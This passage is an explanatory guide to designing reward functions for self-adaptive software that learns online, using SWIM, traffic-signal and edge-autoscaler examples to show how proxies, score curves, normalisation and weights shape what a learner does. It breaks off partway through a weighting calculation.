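# Designing reward functions for self-adaptive software that learns while it runs

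## What self-adaptive software learns from a reward

A self-adaptive system is software that changes its own structure or settings while it runs, in response to what it observes. For example, a web shop might rent more servers when it has many visitors and give them back at night. *A User Study on Explainable Online Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Systems* (Metzger, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) also mentions networks of smart devices and software that manages business processes. The idea took shape in the early 2000s as autonomic computing, when large computer installations were becoming too complex to manage by hand.

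Such a system has two parts. One does the work users came for, such as serving web pages. The other, the adaptation logic, watches the first part and changes it. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems*, trace the usual description of the adaptation logic to a 2003 article by Kephart and Chess, which gives it four functions. It monitors the system and its environment, analyses whether the goals are being met, plans a change if one is needed, and executes the change. All four functions use a shared store of knowledge, so engineers call the arrangement MAPE-K, after the initials. In the web shop, the adaptation logic might measure an average response time of 900 milliseconds (monitoring), compare it with a limit of 750 (analysis), decide to add one server (planning), and start it (execution).

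### Why engineers let the system learn

Developers traditionally fill a self-adaptive system's knowledge store themselves, often with if-then rules. *Feature-Model-Guided Online Learning for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Metzger, Quinton and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a web application that should respond within 500 milliseconds. It offers search and recommendations, and it can log user data at three levels of detail. A developer writes a rule that turns search off when more than 1,000 people use the application at once. The rule relies on an estimate of how much computing power search uses, and that estimate may be wrong. In the example, the application meets its target under that load only with search on, recommendations off and logging at its minimum, so the rule turns search off when it could have stayed on.

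Developers of self-adaptive software face design-time uncertainty. They have to foresee every situation the system will meet in order to specify *when* it should adapt, and they have to know what effect each change will have in order to specify *how*. They may know in principle that extra features slow an application down without knowing by how much. The number of options makes this worse, since ten optional features that can be switched on and off independently already give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations.

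Learning at run time can avoid this problem. The developers leave the rules unspecified, and the system learns them by trying adaptation actions and measuring the results.

### One turn of the learning cycle

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from a numerical score. One turn of the cycle goes like this:

1. The learner receives the current *state*, a set of measurements such as the request rate and the response time.
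2. It picks an *action*, for instance adding a server. Doing nothing is also an action.
3. The system runs for a while and arrives in a *next state*.
4. A formula, the *reward function*, turns the new measurements into a single number, the *reward*.
5. The learner uses that number, together with the next state, to update its *policy*, the rule that picks an action in each state.

The learner tries to maximize the *return*, the sum of rewards over time, rather than the next reward alone. A *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1 usually reduces the weight of later rewards, so the return is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

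The choice of γ can change which action has the higher return, even when the individual rewards stay the same. In an invented example, load is rising and the software can either add a server or cut optional content. Adding a server earns a reward of 0 in the first period, because the machine is still starting and pages are still slow, and 5 in the second. Cutting content earns 2 in each period. With γ = 0.9, the two-step return is 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 for adding the server and 2 + 0.9 × 2 = 3.8 for cutting content, so adding the server has the higher return. With γ = 0.5, the returns are 2.5 and 3.0, so cutting content does.

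Nobody hands the learner these returns in advance, so it has to estimate them. Its estimate of the return from taking a given action in a given state, and acting well afterwards, is the *action-value* or Q-value. Say the current Q-value of adding a server is 3.0. The learner adds one, receives a reward of 0, and reaches a state where the best available action has a Q-value of 5. With γ = 0.9, this experience points to a value of 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. A typical learner then moves its estimate part of the way, perhaps a tenth, from 3.0 to 3.15. After many such corrections, a policy that picks the action with the highest Q-value should pick well. (Some algorithms skip Q-values and adjust the policy directly.)

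Early systems kept the Q-values in a table, with a row for each state. This doesn't work when states are continuous quantities such as response time, because the table would need infinitely many rows and the learner could not apply what it learned at 410 milliseconds to 411. Newer systems instead use a neural network, which generalises between neighbouring states, but no human can read the policy from the network's parameters.

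*Explaining Online Reinforcement Learning Decisions of Self-Adaptive Systems* (Feit, Metzger and Pohl, 2022) compares this cycle with the MAPE-K loop to show which parts the learner replaces. Monitoring and execution stay the same. Action selection replaces both analysis and planning, because the options include "do nothing" and choosing among them also decides whether to adapt. The learned policy replaces the knowledge entered by hand.

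### Learning on a live system

"Online" learning happens during operation, on the system that people are using. The reward therefore reflects real traffic and hardware, which is information developers lacked at design time. But it can reflect only what the monitoring measures. If no sensor measures customers' annoyance, the reward can include it only through a proxy, such as page load time.

The other consequence is that the learner's mistakes affect real users. The learner has to explore, because if it always took the action with the highest Q-value, it would never discover that its estimate for another action was too low. A common method is to take a random action with a small probability that falls as learning proceeds, and otherwise take the action with the highest Q-value. The random action might be to switch on every optional feature at the busiest hour, which would make users wait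 for their pages.

This phase can be long. In the web application that Metzger and colleagues used to study explanations, learning took tens of thousands of steps to settle. At one decision a minute, 20,000 steps would take about two weeks. How well the system performs during that time depends on how sensibly the learner explores. In their 2019 work on feature models, Metzger and colleagues replaced random exploration with a search guided by the structure of the system's features and by how that structure changed when developers updated the software. For a cloud management system, the faster learning cut energy use by 12.0% on average and migrations of virtual machines between computers by 74.3%. These savings came during learning, so they give some idea of what random exploration wastes.

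### SWIM, a simulated web application

Few companies would let researchers experiment on a busy website. Real servers are also costly to set up, experiments on them are slow, and conditions are never exactly the same twice. In *SWIM*, Moreno, Schmerl and Garlan present a simulated web application to which other researchers can attach their own adaptation logic. In five minutes on a laptop, it can simulate a cluster of 60 servers handling 18 hours of traffic, or 29 million requests.

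In SWIM, a load balancer spreads incoming requests over a pool of web servers, which fetch what they need from a database. The traffic can come from recordings of real sites. For instance, in *Context-Aware Proactive Self-Adaptation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) replayed logs from the internet provider ClarkNet and the 1998 football World Cup website.

The main measurements are the request arrival rate, throughput and response time. Feit and colleagues also give their learner the number of active servers, the system's load, and whether a new server is booting. Just after the learner starts a server, the other measurements can look the same as they did just before, so without the boot status it might start another.

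The learner controls the number of servers and the *dimmer*, a value between 0 and 1 that sets the share of requests served with optional content such as recommendations or advertisements. It has five actions: add a server, remove a server, raise the dimmer, lower the dimmer, or do nothing. The dimmer takes effect immediately, but a new server takes time to boot, 60 seconds in some experiments. On the World Cup traffic, Chen and colleagues found that a controller without forecasts responded to a sudden surge only after it had begun, and requests timed out before the extra capacity was ready.

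The owner of such a site wants fast pages, high revenue and low costs. Optional content brings in money but takes computing power, so it slows pages down unless the owner pays for more servers. Feit and colleagues list three reasonable responses to an unexpected rise in traffic. The system can add servers, which keeps pages fast and revenue high but raises costs. It can lower the dimmer, which keeps pages fast and costs low but reduces revenue. Or it can do nothing and let users wait.

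Different controllers do in fact settle in very different places. Pandey, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *POLARIS*, compared several on the ClarkNet traffic, including their own, which uses language models instead of reinforcement learning. A selection of their results:

| Controller | Requests with optional content | Late responses | Average servers | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive 1 (simple rules) | 91.07% | 28.78% | 2.45 | 2,647 |
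| Thallium | 45.56% | 0.30% | 2.00 | 4,659 |
| PLA-SDP | 15.56% | 0.00% | 2.72 | 4,089 |
| CobRA | 89.00% | 3.30% | 3.00 | 5,378 |
| POLARIS with GPT-5 | 95.08% | 6.24% | 2.82 | 5,445 |

No controller is best in every column. PLA-SDP never responds late, but hardly anyone gets the full page. POLARIS has the highest total, but its share of late responses is nearly twice CobRA's. Its lead over CobRA is only about 1%, and Pandey and colleagues took the CobRA figures from an earlier study, so the order of the two matters little. The ranking in the last column depends on an earlier decision about how many recommendations a late page is worth, and a different decision could reorder the table.

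### Goal, utility and reward

What the stakeholders want, the formula that states it, and the number the learner receives can differ, though they are easy to confuse. Much of the trouble with rewards starts where they differ.

The gaps are unusually easy to see in *Comparing Model-Based Predictive Approaches to Self-Adaptation*, where Moreno, Papadopoulos and colleagues simulated an auction website with the same two controls as SWIM. The site's *goals*, in strict order, are to keep the average response time under a limit, to include optional content such as recommendations in as many responses as possible, and to run as few servers as possible. Because the order is strict, the site should never withhold a recommendation just to save on servers.

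The *utility function* scores each outcome by how much it is worth. When responses are on time, the score is the site's revenue, plus a credit for unused servers only if every request carries optional content. When responses are late, the score is a penalty that depends on the traffic.

This formula seems a fair description of the goals, but it can lead a controller to make things worse when the site is so overloaded that every available configuration misses the limit. The penalty is then the same however many servers are running, so a controller could settle on the cheapest option and remove servers. The backlog would grow faster and recovery would become less likely. Moreno and colleagues therefore gave one of their controllers a separate "decision utility", which makes an exception when every option is too slow and prefers the most servers and a lower dimmer. That controller plans ahead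 with a model and does not learn from rewards, but a controller that does learn from them may also need a reward that differs from the formula used to evaluate its results.

For a system that learns, the steering formula is the *reward*. Metzger and colleagues built theirs for SWIM as a weighted sum of scores for user satisfaction, revenue and cost. In such a sum, a gain on one goal can make up for a loss on another, which the auction site's strict ordering does not allow. They also subtracted 0.1 whenever the learner changed anything, partly to account for the computing overhead and partly to discourage a jerky policy. Site owners are unlikely to ask for a less jerky policy, but it is sensible to reward one. The researchers also cite earlier findings that a reward modelled too closely on reality can slow learning, which is another reason for the reward to differ from what owners ask for.

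All of this rests on an assumption called the reward hypothesis. Abel and Herrmann's lecture slides, *Reinforcement Learning* (2025), quote the standard wording, which holds that goals and purposes in general can be understood as maximising the expected sum of one numerical signal. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that researchers should loosen their hold on this assumption and two other habits of thought. An engineer who adopts online reinforcement learning has in practice accepted the hypothesis for that system, but still has to find the signal.

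Learning moves the engineer's judgement from the rules into the reward function, and the opportunities for error move with it. A mistake in a rule tends to have a local effect, such as turning search off at 1,000 users when it should have stayed on, but a mistake in the reward can affect every decision the system learns to make, and no line of code states the resulting behaviour. Feit and colleagues recorded how SWIM responded to rising traffic after learning had settled. The learner went from ten servers down to eight and cut the dimmer from 0.1 to 0, which kept pages fast and costs low but gave up all revenue from optional content. This is one of the three reasonable responses to a surge, and whether it was the right one depends on what the owner wanted. If the owner wanted the revenue, the developers have no faulty rule to correct, so they have to work out what in the reward made this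 choice score highest, change it, and let the system learn again.

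## Turning each goal into a measured score

To change what a learner prefers, developers have to examine the parts of its reward formula. Most of these formulas have a separate part for each goal. A *goal dimension* is one quality the system should achieve, such as low cost or low latency (a short wait for a response). A *reward component* is the part of the reward that scores one goal dimension. Feit and colleagues call it a "reward channel".

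Developers list the goals, then choose a measurement for each and a curve that turns the measurement into a score. In SWIM, for example, "fast pages" could mean a low average response time, a low response time for the slowest tenth of requests, or a high share of requests that meet a time limit. These measurements can rank the same two configurations differently. The curve determines how much a given difference in the measurement changes the score.

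### What to measure

Often developers can't measure what matters, at least not in time for the next decision, so they have to score a measurable stand-in, called a *proxy*. Traffic signals show how much the choice of proxy matters, because researchers have tried many on nearly the same task. A learning signal controller watches a junction and decides which roads get a green light. *A Survey on Traffic Signal Control Methods* (2019) gives the ultimate objective as minimising the travel time of all vehicles, but describes travel time as hard to use as a reward, partly because nobody knows how long a journey takes until it ends, and by then many signals have affected it.

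Zhao, Cahill and Dusparic (2026), in *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control with Reinforcement Learning*, list waiting time, queue length and junction pressure as proxies that researchers have used. *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control under Incidents* (2025) defines pressure as the total queue on the roads into a junction minus the total queue on the roads out. If 12 cars are waiting to enter and 10 are queuing on the exits, the pressure is only 2. The low value reflects the fact that a green light would mostly move cars from one jam to another.

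One might expect a reward for short waits to produce the shortest waits. Cabrejas Egea, Howell and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning Traffic Signal Control*, tested this on a simulated junction in Greater Manchester. They trained the same kind of learner ten times with each reward, kept the best run, and measured the average waiting time per vehicle in 100 scenarios at each of three traffic levels. Some of their results, in seconds:

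| What the reward scored | Light traffic | Medium traffic | Heavy traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average speed, scaled by demand | 6.13 | 8.22 | 14.33 |
| Average speed | 6.24 | 8.61 | 14.95 |
| Queue length | 6.59 | 8.97 | 16.21 |
| Waiting time | 6.64 | 11.88 | 26.27 |
| Change in waiting time | 7.15 | 16.59 | 29.21 |
| Vehicles let through | 28.02 | 51.16 | 55.72 |

In heavy traffic, waits were little more than half as long when the reward was based on speed as when it was based on waiting time. Cabrejas Egea and colleagues suggest two reasons. A car crawling through a jam lowers the average speed but adds nothing to waiting time, because it hasn't stopped. Waiting time also accumulates, so part of the score reflects what happened before the latest decision, whereas speed is measured at a single moment. They kept the best of ten runs, so the table shows what each reward can achieve rather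 than how a typical run would perform.

*Momentum Based Reward Design for Low Emission Traffic Signal Control* (Mundane, Manoharan and Singh, 2026) also compared several rewards using one learner, but found a different order. Penalising waiting time gave an average wait of 320 seconds, while rewarding the reduction in waiting time since the last decision gave 4.4 seconds. In Manchester, the second reward had performed slightly worse than the first. The junctions, traffic and learner details all differed, so it's hard to say what caused the reversal, but an engineer needs to test any proxy from the literature on the system at hand before using it.

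The learner with the 320-second waits also had the shortest average travel time, 22.6 seconds against 42 to 50 for the other learners. But it let only 381 vehicles through, while the others let through more than 650. The travel-time average probably covers only vehicles that finished their journeys, which would exclude the cars stuck at the junction. Similarly, a website's average latency can improve as service gets worse if the slowest requests time out and the monitoring leaves them out.

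A proxy also has to vary with the learner's actions. In *LightSim*, Su and Deng (2026) trained four learners on a simulated junction, each with a different reward, and judged them all by the queues they left. Rewarding the number of vehicles let through gave the worst queues. All four learners let through almost the same number, between 17,938 and 17,943, because every car got through sooner or later. The count was therefore of little use for telling which signal timing was better. Rewarding low pressure gave the best queues, better even than rewarding short queues.

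Developers also have to decide whom to count. In a queue length, a full bus counts the same as a car with one person in it. *Human-Centric Traffic Signal Control for Equity* (2026) describes a 2025 method that instead counts the travellers a delay affects, including bus passengers and pedestrians.

### Which curve to use

The shape of the curve that converts quality into a score matters because the learner adds scores over time and across goals. If a system had one goal and made one decision whose outcome was certain, any curve that rises with quality would lead to the same choice.

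A *linear* score gives each additional unit the same value. This suits money, since the tenth server costs as much as the second. It suits latency less well, because users may not notice the difference between 10 and 20 milliseconds.

A *stepped* score is high on one side of a limit and low on the other. It suits a service-level objective (SLO), a stated target such as answering 99% of requests within 50 milliseconds. Moreno and colleagues used a stepped score for their auction site, with a limit of 0.75 seconds, well below the roughly four seconds they assumed users would tolerate. But response times of 0.8 seconds and 8 seconds score the same, so a learner far over the limit gets no signal when response times improve but stay above it.

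*Piecewise* curves join several straight lines. They can be flat where performance is good enough, steep where users start to notice problems, and less steep beyond that, but the developer has to justify each change in slope.

A *bell-shaped* curve fits quantities that can be too high or too low. For example, low processor use wastes money, and high use leaves no room for a surge in demand. The curve is almost flat far from its centre, so a learner that starts there gets little guidance.

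A *quadratic* score squares the distance from the ideal, so large errors count disproportionately. Cutting an error from 3 to 2 lowers the penalty by 5 points, while cutting it from 1 to 0 lowers it by only 1. This encourages a controller to deal with its worst problem first, but a single extreme reading can also dominate the score. CobRA, one of the controllers that Moreno and colleagues compared, minimises squared gaps between desired and measured values of response time, server count and dimmer. In practice, squaring may have little effect. When Cabrejas Egea and colleagues squared the total queue length, waits in heavy traffic were 16.22 seconds instead of 16.21. Which quantity they measured affected the results far more than whether they squared it.

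### SWIM's three scores

Feit and colleagues score SWIM with one formula per goal. They use *a* for both a weight and the arrival rate of requests, and *c* for both a weight and the price of a server, so λ is the arrival rate below and *p* is the price of one server per second.

User satisfaction depends on the average latency *x*, in seconds:

- 0.5, when x ≤ 0.02
- 0.5 − (x − 0.02)/0.98, when x is between 0.02 and 1
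- −0.5 − (x − 1)/20, when x ≥ 1

The other two formulas are:

- revenue = τ · λ · (d · R_O + (1 − d) · R_M)
- cost = −τ · p · s

Here τ is the length of the interval between decisions, *d* is the dimmer value and *s* is the number of servers. R_O is the reward for a request with optional content and R_M the reward for one without.

If a basic page earns 1 point and a page with recommendations earns 1.5, a 60-second interval with 30 requests per second produces revenue of 1,800 points with the dimmer at 0 and 2,700 with it at 1. Satisfaction can never exceed 0.5, so with point values like these the developer would have to put the scores on a common scale before adding them.

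The length of the interval, τ, also affects how much each goal counts, because revenue and cost grow with τ but satisfaction doesn't. If a developer lengthened the interval from one minute to two, revenue and cost would unintentionally count twice as much relative to satisfaction. *Assessment of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Modal Urban Traffic Control* (2020) includes a remedy for a similar problem at junctions, where green phases vary in length. It divides the queue score by the length of the phase, which gives a score per unit of time.

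The revenue formula counts every request that arrives, whether or not the site answers it promptly. Metzger and colleagues adapted the formula from Moreno and colleagues, who counted revenue only when the average response was on time. Once the formula is split into separate scores, a badly overloaded site still earns full revenue with the dimmer at 1. Only the satisfaction score discourages this, and its effect is weak when latency is high.

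Feit and colleagues do not calculate how weakly, but the slopes follow from their formula. Between 0.02 seconds and 1 second, each additional second of latency costs 1/0.98, or about 1.02 points. Above 1 second it costs 1/20, or 0.05 points. The curve is therefore about twenty times steeper below 1 second than above it:

| Average latency | Satisfaction score |
|---|---|
| 0.02 s | 0.50 |
| 0.5 s | 0.01 |
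| 1 s | −0.50 |
| 3 s | −0.60 |
| 5 s | −0.70 |
| 10 s | −0.95 |

Suppose the site is overloaded and pages take 5 seconds to load. Cutting that to 3 seconds earns 0.1 points, about as much as going from 0.5 to 0.4 seconds, which few users would notice. The gain is also no larger than the 0.1 penalty that Feit and colleagues apply for each component changed. However, the penalty applies only once, while the lower latency may last, and a full recovery to 0.5 seconds would earn 0.71 points per interval, so complete recovery is still well rewarded. But if recovery takes several steps, the early ones earn very little, and a learner that has not yet tried the whole sequence may not discover the larger reward.

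The bend at 1 second also affects how the learner spreads delays over time. Two minutes with a latency of 1 second score −1 in total. One minute at 0.02 seconds and one at 10 seconds score −0.45, which is better, though most site owners would probably prefer the two minutes at 1 second. A squared penalty on latency would reverse the order, because the penalties would total 2 for the steady case and about 100 for the uneven one.

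The gentle slope is useful because, if the steep line continued, a latency of 10 seconds would score about −9.7, and one bad interval could outweigh many good ones. A slope of 0.05 is also better than the flat penalty that required an exception for the auction site. The position of the bend is harder to defend, because if users do give up at around four seconds, the curve is nearly flat where the site starts losing them.

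### A learner that chooses its own target

In *Learning to Remember*, Shaikh, Reali and Femminella (2026) built a learner that manages serverless functions "at the edge", meaning small programs that a platform starts on demand on computers close to the users. The platform, Kubernetes, runs several copies of a program, called *replicas*. Every minute, the learner picks a target for processor use of 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%, and Kubernetes automatically adds or removes replicas to approach that target. The learner can also multiply the rate of incoming requests.

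The reward has four components:

| Goal | Measurement | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Fast responses | Average latency | 1 up to 20 ms, then a straight line down to 0.5 at 50 ms; beyond that it drops to 0 and falls to −1 |
| Efficient use of processors | Gap between actual use and the chosen target | 1 within 10 percentage points, then a bell curve |
| Reliability | Share of requests that succeed | 1 from 99% upwards, otherwise the logarithm of the share |
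| Stability | Replicas added or removed | −0.1 per replica for changes of up to two, −0.5 per replica for larger ones |

Some of these curves have odd consequences. With natural logarithms, a fall in the success rate from 99% to 98% lowers the reliability score by 1.02 points, while a further fall to 50% lowers it by only 0.67, so in practice the score is a step function. Adding four replicas at once lowers the stability score by 2 points, but adding two and then two more lowers it by only 0.4 in total, so the score discourages a quick response to a surge. The latency formula divides the excess over 50 milliseconds by 0.1 but doesn't give a unit for the 0.1. If the unit is seconds, the score declines gradually and reaches −1 at 250 milliseconds. If it is milliseconds, the score drops to −1 almost immediately, at 50.2 milliseconds.

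The processor score is the most unusual, because its bell curve is centred on whatever target the learner has just chosen. Shaikh and colleagues designed it this way to reward consistency, meaning that the learner declares a target and then provides the capacity that matches it. They argue that a fixed ideal often makes the learner and Kubernetes's own control loop work against each other. Also, no single level of processor use is right for all conditions, since bursty traffic needs more slack than steady traffic.

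But this kind of score doesn't measure whether the target was sensible. Processor use of 30% with a target of 30% scores 1, and so does 90% with a target of 90%, although the first needs three times as many replicas for the same work. No other component penalizes running a replica, and the stability score penalizes only changes in the number of replicas. The main limit on waste is that the developers allowed no target below 30%.

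In all ten runs, on two clusters of machines, the learner chose the 30% target most of the time, and actual use averaged about 16%. At 16% use, the bell curve gives an efficiency score of 0.92 for a target of 30%, 0.63 for 50%, 0.31 for 70% and 0.11 for 90%. The learner could therefore score close to the maximum for efficiency while using about a sixth of the processor time reserved for it. When Shaikh and colleagues gave a trained learner only the latest measurements instead of the last eight, it switched to the 90% target and use rose to about 55%. With that target and average use, the efficiency score is only about 0.6, so the learner scored lower on efficiency even though it used more of the reserved processor time.

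Low processor use may not be a mistake here, because latency has the largest weight in the reward and spare capacity helped the learner absorb bursts. On the same traffic, a common rule-based autoscaler called KEDA ran about twice as many replicas. Still, the efficiency score gives little evidence either way, because the learner changes both the target and the performance measured against it. It seems safer to let the learner choose the target as an action but to score cost with something it can't set, such as SWIM's fixed price per server. The consistency score could stay too.

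### Averages, slow requests and unreliable readings

Both SWIM and the edge autoscaler score *average* latency, which can hide slow service for a minority of users. Suppose 88 of 100 requests take 15 milliseconds and the other 12 take 300. The average is 49.2 milliseconds, just under the autoscaler's 50-millisecond limit, and the latency score is a respectable 0.51, even though 12% of requests took twenty times as long as the rest.

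Engineers track slow requests with *tail latency*, usually given as a percentile. The 90th percentile, or P90, is the time within which 90% of requests finish, which is 300 milliseconds in this example. When Shaikh and colleagues measured KEDA, its average latency stayed at or below 50 milliseconds in every interval, but its P90 exceeded 50 milliseconds in about 5% of intervals, including 24 in a row (24 minutes).

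High percentiles can be noisy rewards because they depend on few requests. In an interval with 50 requests, the 99th percentile is essentially the slowest request, so a single unlucky one can change the score. A compromise is to score the share of requests that exceed the limit. This counts every slow request and is usually steadier than a high percentile, but it ignores how slow each one was.

The available sensors further limit which quantities a reward can use. Cabrejas Egea and colleagues point out that wire loops in the road are enough to measure queues, while waiting times require equipment that can recognise individual vehicles. Mundane and colleagues wanted to lower carbon dioxide emissions but considered emission estimates noisy and computationally demanding, so they rewarded average speed instead. In their simulation, emissions were 14.3 kilograms with the speed reward and 16.8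 kilograms with a queue-length reward. They did not test a reward based on emission estimates, so it is unknown whether one would have done better.

Readings can also come too late or too rarely. Shaikh and colleagues sample processor use once a minute, so a ten-second burst may hardly show. Developers can smooth noisy readings by averaging the last few, but this delays the score. If the average covers three intervals, the first reward after an action includes only a third of the action's immediate effect, and the rest arrives when the learner may already have done something else.

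The effect of measurement noise depends on the shape of the curve. On the autoscaler's straight section, reading 32 milliseconds instead of 30 changes the latency score by 0.03. At the limit, reading 51 instead of 49 drops the score from 0.52 to zero or below. A learner operating close to the limit would receive very different rewards for nearly identical results, and would need many more trials to learn which actions helped. If the measurements are noisy, a short, steep slope around the limit is better than a jump.

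## Combining the scores with weights

A learner needs a single number, so developers have to combine the component scores. The usual method is a *weighted sum*, also called linear scalarisation, which multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results:

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

The main advantage of a weighted sum is that ordinary learning algorithms work with it unchanged. The return is also a sum, so adding up the weighted rewards over time gives the same total as adding up each component separately and then weighting the totals. Only the ratios between the weights affect which policy is best, so weights of 4, 2 and 1 represent the same preferences as 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14.

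### A weight depends on its component's range

A goal's influence on the reward depends on the range of its score as well as its weight. In the edge autoscaler, Shaikh and colleagues give latency a weight of 0.55, processor efficiency 0.25, reliability 0.12 and stability 0.08. They intended latency to dominate, and most of the time it probably does. But the latency score always lies between −1 and 1, so after weighting it can change the reward by at most 1.1 per interval. The stability score can fall much further. It loses half a point per replica whenever more than two replicas start or stop in an interval, and the platform allows up to 100. A jump of 28 replicas lowers the reward by 0.08 × 14 = 1.12, which is more than the difference between the best and worst possible latency scores after weighting. Such jumps may be rare, but a large surge would require them.

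The opposite happens in Znn.com, a web application that researchers use as a test case. *Hybrid Planning with Receding Horizon* (2021) gives response time a weight of 0.4 and content quality a weight of 0.2. The response-time score is 1 − RT/90, because sessions time out after 90 seconds. If response times normally vary between 0.5 and 3 seconds, the score changes by only 2.5/90, or 0.028, which is 0.011 after weighting. If content quality varies from 0 to 1, it contributes up to 0.2, eighteen times as much, although its weight is half as large.

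Developers can make weights easier to compare by *normalising* the components, which means rescaling them to a common range. A widely used formula, (x − min)/(max − min), turns the lowest value into 0 and the highest into 1. The weight then describes the value of moving a component from one end of its range to the other. Choosing the range is still a judgement about importance. If Znn.com's developers replaced the 90 seconds with 3, each second of delay would count 30 times as much.

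### When the range moves

Developers often don't know in advance what range a measurement will have, so they might let the software normalise with the lowest and highest values recorded so far. This can go badly wrong on a live system, because a single extreme value can stretch the range. If latency has stayed between 0.1 and 0.5 seconds, the difference between those two values is worth a full point. Then a surge pushes latency to 5 seconds for one minute. The recorded range now runs from 0.1 to 5, and the difference between 0.1 and 0.5 seconds is worth only 0.08 points. The learner now has about a twelfth of its former incentive to keep pages fast, even though the weights haven't changed.

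The change also makes the learner's existing Q-values inaccurate, because they are sums of rewards on the old scale. Many learners, including the one that Feit and colleagues use for SWIM, also store past experiences with their rewards and keep training on random samples of them. The samples then mix old and new rewards that differ for the same latency.

Large shifts in load are easy to find. Shaikh and colleagues replayed recorded traffic from different days, and the average test load in the heaviest case was 4.7 times that in the lightest. In one case, the training load was 4.2 times the test load. A range taken from that training data would have fit the test poorly.

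It seems better to fix the range at limits that matter to the stakeholders and to clip values outside it. For latency, the limits could be the point at which users stop noticing improvements and the point at which they leave. Clipping has the same drawback as a stepped score, so a gentle slope beyond the limits may be better. If the range has to change, the developers should treat this as a change to the reward function and let the system learn again.

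### Weights as exchange rates

Once the units are fixed, the ratio of two weights is an exchange rate, the amount of one thing the learner should give up to gain a unit of another. Calculating this rate is a quick way to check whether a reward is sensible.

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) uses a simulation called CitiBikes, modelled on New York's bike-sharing scheme. The learner moves bikes between five stations to meet customer demand. The reward is −100 for each missing bike and −0.01 for each bike moved. The penalty for one missing bike therefore equals the penalty for moving 100/0.01 = 10,000 bikes, but the learner can move at most 10 per step.

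Moving bikes adds a penalty of at most 0.1 per step, a thousandth of the penalty for one shortage. Moving ten bikes is worthwhile if it has more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing a shortage. In effect, the second term only breaks ties between plans that serve customers equally well. It may not do even that reliably, since a learner whose estimates vary by tens of points because of random demand will have difficulty detecting a difference of 0.1.

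This may be fine for a simulation meant to produce a reasonable policy to explain, but a real operator pays for vans and drivers. If a lost rental cost $4 and moving a bike cost $1 (invented figures), the exchange rate would be 4, and a move would need more than a 25% chance of preventing a shortage to be worthwhile.

The SWIM calculation takes another step, because the latency score is a curve. Feit and colleagues weight user satisfaction by 4, revenue by 2 and cost by 1. Suppose an extra server lowers latency and the dimmer stays where it is, so revenue doesn't change. The server is worth its cost if four times the gain in satisfaction exceeds the cost score of running it for one interval. Between 0.02 seconds and 1 second, satisfaction rises by 1/0.98 points per second saved, and above 1 second by 1/20. With *k* as the cost of a server per interval, the required saving is 0.98*k*/4 seconds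 in the first case and 20*k*/4 in the second. For some illustrative values of *k*:

| Cost of one server per interval | Saving needed below 1 s | Saving needed above 1 s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 points | 4.9 ms | 100 ms |
| 0.1 points | 24.5 ms | 500 ms |
| 0.4 points | 98 ms | 2 s |
| 1 point | 245 ms | 5 s |

The weights are 4 and 1 in every row, yet the time saving that justifies another server ranges from 5 milliseconds to 5 seconds. An owner can therefore agree that satisfaction is "four times as important as cost" without deciding how much faster pages must get to justify another server. It would be more useful to ask the owner about one cell of the table, for example whether making pages 25 milliseconds faster is worth renting another server.

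Starting the server also incurs the one-off 0.1 penalty for making a change. This penalty applies to each component, so it totals 0.7 if the weights multiply it. With *k* = 0.1, a server that saves 37 milliseconds adds 0.15 points per interval and subtracts 0.1, a net gain of 0.05, so it needs 14 intervals to make up for the 0.7 penalty.

The trade-off between revenue and satisfaction also changes with traffic, because only revenue grows with the number of requests. Suppose raising the dimmer by one step adds 0.05 points of revenue at 30 requests per second. After weighting, that gain offsets 24.5 milliseconds of extra latency below the 1-second bend. At 60 requests per second, the same step offsets 49 milliseconds. The learner will therefore accept twice the delay when twice as many people experience it, which is surely unintended.

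One solution is to multiply satisfaction by the number of requests as well. Chen and colleagues leave the number of requests out of their revenue score for SWIM, so the score depends only on the dimmer and the revenue from each type of page, and its range stays fixed. But their cost score still counts whole servers, so it doesn't reflect that a server is cheaper per request when the site is busy. If developers score some goals per request and others per interval, the exchange rates between those goals will change with the load.

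Designers can work out some of these rates in money. *A cost-benefit analysis of low latency via added utilization* (2013) used estimates that Google earned $0.0231 per search and that a 400-millisecond saving raised this by 0.74%. Each hour of waiting removed was therefore worth $1.54 to Google, and the equivalent figure for Bing was $2.43. At the Google rate, a server costing an illustrative $0.10 an hour would have to remove 234 seconds of waiting per hour to pay for itself. For a site with 30 requests per second, that is 2.2 milliseconds per request. An ordinary page probably earns less than a search, so most sites would need a larger saving.

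In *Proactive Self-Adaptation under Uncertainty* (2015), Moreno, Cámara and colleagues measure utility entirely in money. For an auction website much like SWIM, they add up the revenue from responses that arrive on time and subtract the cost of every server after the first. The prices serve as the weights, so nobody has to decide how important revenue is. But the method needs a price for everything. Users' annoyance counts only as lost revenue, because a late response earns nothing.

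### How developers choose the weights

When there is no price to use, most developers seem to rely on trial and error. Shaikh and colleagues tuned their weights over several rounds, guided by an order of priorities. Feit and colleagues also chose theirs by experiment, and they state two criteria. The first is that no component should dominate so much that the others don't affect which action the learner picks. The second, less important criterion is that the reward should stay as close as possible to SWIM's original utility function.

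The first criterion suits their research on explaining trade-offs, because a learner that follows a single goal has no trade-offs to explain. A website's owner may not want the same thing, and might be happy for the software to base every decision on latency during a surge. The weights of 4, 2 and 1 are therefore weak evidence of how a real site should value its goals, and other developers shouldn't copy them for that purpose.

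Stakeholders can also be asked to compare goals two at a time. The best-known version of this approach is the *analytic hierarchy process* (AHP). Suppose an owner judges latency to be twice as important as revenue, revenue twice as important as cost, and latency four times as important as cost. These answers are fully consistent and give weights of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, the same ratios as in SWIM.

People's answers rarely fit together so well. If the owner had said that latency was eight times as important as cost, the three answers would conflict, because two times two is four. AHP then finds a compromise. One way is to take the geometric mean of each goal's comparisons, with 1 for its comparison with itself:

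- latency: (1 × 2 × 8)^⅓ = 2.52
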